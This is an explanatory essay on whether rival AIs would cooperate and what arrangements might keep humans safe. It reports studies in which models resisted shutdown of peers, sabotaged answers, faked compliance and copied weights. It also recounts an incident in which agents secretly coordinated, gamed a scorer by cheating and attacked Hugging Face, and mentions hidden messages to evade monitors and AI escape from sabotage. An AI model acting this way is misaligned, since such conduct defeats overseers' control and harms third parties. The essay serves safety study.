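Several proposals for keeping humans safe, including Brin's, depend on AIs acting against one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* suggests that today's models may be reluctant to do this. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks where following instructions would lead to another AI's shutdown. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one case in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

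All eight models sometimes protected another AI without being asked to. The experimenters had told them only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them in the past. The models put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or copied the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine. The highest rate for any of these behaviours was 99 per cent. Models did more to protect peers that had been cooperative, but they also protected uncooperative ones. They resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

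In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the behaviour could come from "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or perhaps from something like solidarity among AIs. An AI with a general aversion to harming others might spare people as well, and would be a less frightening rival to other AIs. An AI that felt solidarity only with other AIs would make a poor monitor and might join a deal that left humans out. Experimenters could help distinguish the two explanations by replacing the other AI with something that mattered only to a person, such as the sole copy of someone's family photographs.

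The name OpenBrain may also have influenced the results. It belongs to the leading AI company in AI 2027, a scenario in which rival AIs secretly cooperate against humans, and a model that had learned that story might have recognised the name and continued the plot. The model also neither loses nor gains anything by deleting a server in a test. If system B were about to overtake system A, A would have a strong reason to let humans switch B off, and these tests don't measure whether sympathy for B would outweigh that reason.

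Models can also coordinate in secret. Borah cites earlier experiments in which models agreed on false reports and hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and notes that more capable models were better at this.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale outside any game. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

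*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. More than 50 agents joined in within hours. By 13 July the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

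The agents wanted a passing score. Many had already worked out the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check that record, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

The group quickly became organised. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Agents adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. After some agents impersonated others, the group began to sign messages cryptographically. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Cooperation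 sometimes broke down, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent complaining that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

Agents often recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the message board at the time joined it, most of them quickly. They thought it would be useful to everyone and were generally inclined to help their "peers". In a case OpenAI describes, one agent hesitated over doing unauthorised harm, and another then wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

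Unlike A and B, these agents were not rivals, since none of them lost anything when another passed. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams, and believes that the habit spread to situations where it had told them to work alone. But being copies isn't enough to make AIs cooperate. Copies of one model attacked each other in Chupilkin's game, and in Payne's, Claude used nuclear weapons against a copy of itself by the fourth turn. The prompts in those games made the copies enemies, whereas the agents in July shared a problem.

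The incident is much better evidence than the games about what AIs can do when humans haven't planned for it, because nobody had given these agents a role in a conspiracy scenario and the damage was real. It also bears on Drexler's advice to limit the channels between AIs. Agents had used an earlier message board during training in May and June. When engineers rebuilt the system after an outage in early July, OpenAI erased the board without realising how important it was. The agents had a new board about a day after the tests restarted.

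These agents were still far from being superintelligences with a future to protect. Most of the leading agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and the attack faded. A and B would have prepared for the possibility of being shut down from outside.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model that did most of the work in the attack. There were far too many records for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of Sol had joined the attack. They didn't catch Sol lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

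## What could make cooperation stable among several AIs?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without a treaty because nearly all of them were copies of one model and had the same problem to solve. But A and B want different things and could destroy each other, so something would have to hold them to an arrangement. Researchers have suggested making peace more profitable, giving AIs legal rights, building limits into their chips, threatening sabotage, and banning some kinds of competitor. Most of these proposals began as ways to keep the peace between states, or between humans and AIs. An arrangement between A and B could keep the peace perfectly and still leave people with nothing.

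### A pie a thousand times larger

Drexler (2018) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that rivals have less reason to fight over resources when the total is about to grow enormously. Suppose A and B each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and A takes nine-tenths of the new total, B ends up with 0.15 units, down from 0.5. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes the same share, B ends up with 100 units, 200 times what it had.

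If A's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what it has, as Drexler assumes, A also gains little by grabbing a larger share. Growing from half a unit to 500 would then add about 6.9 to its satisfaction, while going from 500 to 900 would add only 0.6. Trying for the 900 might start a war, so A may do better to settle for a share that B will accept.

Suppose A can have 500 units for certain or gamble on getting 900. The table shows how likely A must be to win for the gamble to be worthwhile.

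| How A values resources | If losing leaves it 1 unit | If losing leaves it 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit matters less (logarithmic) | 91% | 73% |
| Every unit matters equally (linear) | 56% | 50% |

Abundance discourages an AI with logarithmic utility from gambles in which it could lose almost everything, but an AI that values every unit of resources equally would gamble at only slightly better than even odds.

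In a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler says the parties have to weigh the whole expansion in a single decision. If A's utility is logarithmic, then once it has its 500 units, it values going from 500 to 900 as much as it once valued going from 0.5 to 0.9. A and B should therefore agree on the division before the growth happens.

Humans benefit from this argument only if somebody might defend them. Suppose they hold one of the thousand units and A already has 500. A logarithmic A should leave the humans' unit alone if seizing it has more than about a one-in-3,000 chance of starting a war that leaves A with a single unit. For a linear A, the chance would have to be more than one in 500. But if nobody would respond, either kind of AI gains by taking the unit, unless it cares about the people who hold it.

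The argument also leaves out fear. A might have no use for 900 units and still worry about what B could do with 500. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* discusses this problem between rival states. If both sides pursue defence, each gets a payoff of 95. A side that dominates an unprepared rival gets 100, and the rival gets −100. If both try to dominate, each might get anything between −100 and 100.

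If that last outcome averages zero, the two sides are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. To escape it, Drexler proposes having AIs design and build defensive weapons on a huge scale, with inspections to confirm that the weapons can only defend. With his payoffs, even fairly unreliable inspections could deter an attempt at domination. If a rival that noticed the attempt could still turn it into an even contest, a 5 per cent chance of being noticed would cancel the gain. However, the side that holds back loses 100 whenever an attempt goes unnoticed, so it would want much better inspections before relying on them.

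Nobody knows whether such defences are possible. Drexler assumes that advanced AI in the right positions can thwart anything, and gives the example of AIs that monitor gene synthesis everywhere to prevent engineered pandemics. He recognises that this could turn dystopian.

### How much would an AI gamble?

An AI that wants paperclips may value its last unit of resources as much as its first, because each makes the same number of paperclips. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers what humans would have to offer such an AI to keep it from rebelling. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources.

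An AI whose satisfaction levelled off quickly as it gained money would accept far less. In Forethought's example, w dollars are worth 1 − e^(−0.01w) to the AI, so the first $300 give it 95 per cent of all the satisfaction that money can bring. The AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that rebellion would succeed and a 51 per cent chance that humans would pay what they promised. It would then cooperate for about $394. A far less cautious AI, with 0.000001 in the formula instead of 0.01, would accept about $3.94 million.

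Both sums depend on the AI thinking it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it saw a 51 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of being paid, no sum would be enough. Forethought accepts that such deals fail with AIs that are nearly certain to win, and proposes making them with earlier, weaker AIs that could then help align later ones.

Today's models differ in how much risk they accept. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.3 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 more cautious still, often refusing to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict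 what it will do when it can act.

Developers might be able to train an AI to be cautious, but they can afford to do so only with small bets. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that the caution partly carries over to enormous stakes. Training raised how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, chose the safe, cooperative option at those stakes from about 2 per cent to between 46 and 67 per cent, depending on the method. That is a large change, but a superintelligence that gambled on a third of its opportunities to take over would still be extremely dangerous.

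Having a rival could also undo the effect of this training. An AI that is cautious about losing wealth still has a motive to acquire more to defend itself, and if it greatly feared losing what it had, it might arm sooner.

### Contracts and property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein start from a legal system in which an AI owns nothing and people can switch it off or retrain it as they like. These rules put humans and the AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by disempowering the other than by leaving it alone.

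Salib and Goldstein argue that simply forbidding people to harm AIs would have little effect. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make a long series of small trades without either having to trust the other with much at once.

Suppose an AI can gain 50 by conquest, and peace without trade is worth 2 a year to it. If it values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, peace is worth 20 in total, so the AI attacks. If trade adds 4 a year, peace is worth 60, so the AI is better off trading. But if the AI later becomes so capable that conquest is worth 100, trade has to add more than 8 a year to prevent an attack.

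This works only if the AI is patient. If it valued each year half as much as the one before, peace with trade would be worth only 12. Saklakov finds that impatience can make an AI safer when the rewards of conquest arrive later, because a short-sighted AI won't give up anything now to gain control of the future. Developers who made their AIs impatient for this reason might remove the AIs' motive to honour long contracts.

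Critics ask what would enforce these rights. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the law on AI agents' contracts and liability for harm is still underdeveloped, which is an especially serious problem for agents that work with little or no human oversight. Enforcement is harder when AIs can copy themselves. If an AI borrows money, makes a thousand copies of itself and deletes the original, a court has to decide which copies owe the debt. Making all of them liable would help if the court could find them.

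The AIs' growth is a greater difficulty. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent as much wealth as humans and double it every year, while human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The AIs would be richer than all humans combined in a little over seven years. A court can enforce a judgment against a company because the state is far stronger than the company, but the state would no longer be far stronger than the AIs.

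The AIs might keep enforcing the law because they need it among themselves, as Guive hopes. If so, the rights could protect both humans and the peace between A and B, but only if the AIs kept humans in the same legal system. Human legislators could make that more likely by bringing AIs into existing law while the AIs are still weak. Excluding humans later would then mean changing rules that the AIs' own property depended on.

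### Chips that report on themselves

A and B would find it easier to keep a treaty if each could check what the other was doing. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a stable partnership between humans and AIs requires each side to know what the other wants, to believe that the other is trying to accommodate it, and to be able to detect and punish betrayals. The paper also argues that AI development today meets none of these three requirements. Even developers can't read an AI's goals, and an AI can do nothing about humans who break a deal.

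Hardware could help most with detection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe several features that manufacturers could add to AI chips, many of them by updating the chips' built-in software:

- A chip could measure how long signals take to travel between it and known landmarks, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. (A reply that arrives within a millisecond has come from no more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.)
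- It could stop working unless it regularly proved that nobody had tampered with it.
- It could connect only to approved chips, so that nobody could secretly assemble thousands of them to train a new model.
- It could run finished models but refuse to train new ones without permission.

Inspectors would still need to see what some data centres were doing, but a human inspector might learn secrets the owner wants to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, though they call this speculative.

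The faster the AIs can grow, the less time inspectors would have to catch cheating. Suppose A and B are the same size and agree to stop expanding, but B secretly continues. If A is safe until B is 20 per cent larger, and B's industry doubles every year, inspectors have about three months to notice. If it doubles every month, they have about eight days. They would have a month if A could hold off a rival twice its size, so better defences would also make inspection easier.

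Hendrycks and colleagues designed these features mainly to keep chips away from smugglers and terrorists. They would be less effective against A and B, which could design their own chips and build them in hidden factories. The features also reveal little about an AI's goals, though they do limit how much computing it can do.

Somebody also has to control the permissions. If A could withhold permission from B's chips, B would see that as a weapon. The chips could require signatures from both A and B, which would help keep the peace between them but give humans no say. Humans would gain leverage if the chips also required a human signature, because they could then refuse to let either AI train a successor until both had handed over part of the promised share. For this to work, people would have to build the locks into nearly all advanced chips before the AIs could manufacture their own.

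### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a treaty without a threat of force. They argue that the leading AI powers are already approaching a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that raced to build a superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to begin.

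Their escalation ladder starts with spying on developers. The next steps are covert attacks that ruin a training run or make chips fail, then open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant, then missile strikes on data centres. The top step is threatening targets unrelated to AI.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this escalation ladder common knowledge, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also mention joint off-switches. They hope fear of sabotage will push states to be more open, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

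In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr and his colleagues reply that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Rivals can't easily tell when a training run is about to produce a superintelligence. Suppose one project in twenty is dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A state that attacked whenever it saw the sign would hit about two harmless projects for every dangerous one. Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so intensely that it is likely to misread something.

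Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that moved fast enough might finish its superintelligence before it was attacked and use it to block the attack. He adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first.

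He would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch them closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their own societies and data centres hard to cripple. This could work well if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects. But if one side's AI started doubling in capability every two weeks, the other would have little time to catch up and might regret its promise. Hiding and dispersing data centres would also make inspections harder and could look like preparation for an attack, as A's bunkers did to B.

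MAIM delays superintelligence and preserves human leverage, so it could protect humans as long as humans make the threats and the AIs depend on large data centres. But an AI that expected people to sabotage it would have a reason to escape first. Once A and B had copies of themselves in hundreds of hidden places, humans could no longer disable them. A and B might still deter each other with the same threats, but that would not stop either of them from attacking humans.

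### Forbidding some kinds of competitor

None of these arrangements would reliably restrain the power-maximising rivals that worry Carlsmith. Such a rival might obey a treaty as long as A could punish it, but would keep looking for a way out of it.

Carlsmith proposes stopping such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to be a problem. Governments or a coalition of AIs could forbid anyone to create them and limit how fast any AI may copy itself, build weapons or expand into space.

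A ban on power-maximisers would be difficult to apply, because an AI's desire for power could start out slight and grow with each new version. Inspectors who waited for an obvious case might be too late to stop it. If they acted on the slightest sign, they could ban AIs that differed little from an ambitious company. Limits on growth are easier to check, because inspectors can count factories without having to work out what an AI wants.

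Whoever enforces the limits has to be able to overpower both A and B, and would therefore be a singleton. People would depend on its good intentions, much as they would have depended on A's without B. Carlsmith points out that people who argue for central control tend to picture their favourite version of it, and may get a totalitarian or incompetent one. Even a competent enforcer could end learning and experiment. Still, he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of central control, at least over power-maximisers.

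A ban protects humans only if its rules cover them. A and B could limit each other's armies and launches and still divide the Earth between themselves. Humans would have to insist on their share while the AIs still needed human agreement. At that stage, people would also know least about which limits were wise. They could reduce the danger of a lasting mistake by starting with narrow limits that expired unless everyone renewed them.

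A temporary ban on launching probes to other stars might be a good first step. If Sandberg is right that a later, faster probe can overtake an earlier one, A and B would lose very little by waiting. Inspectors could watch launch sites without looking inside anyone's home or any AI's mind. Inspections would need to start before either AI had a launch site in space that humans couldn't see.
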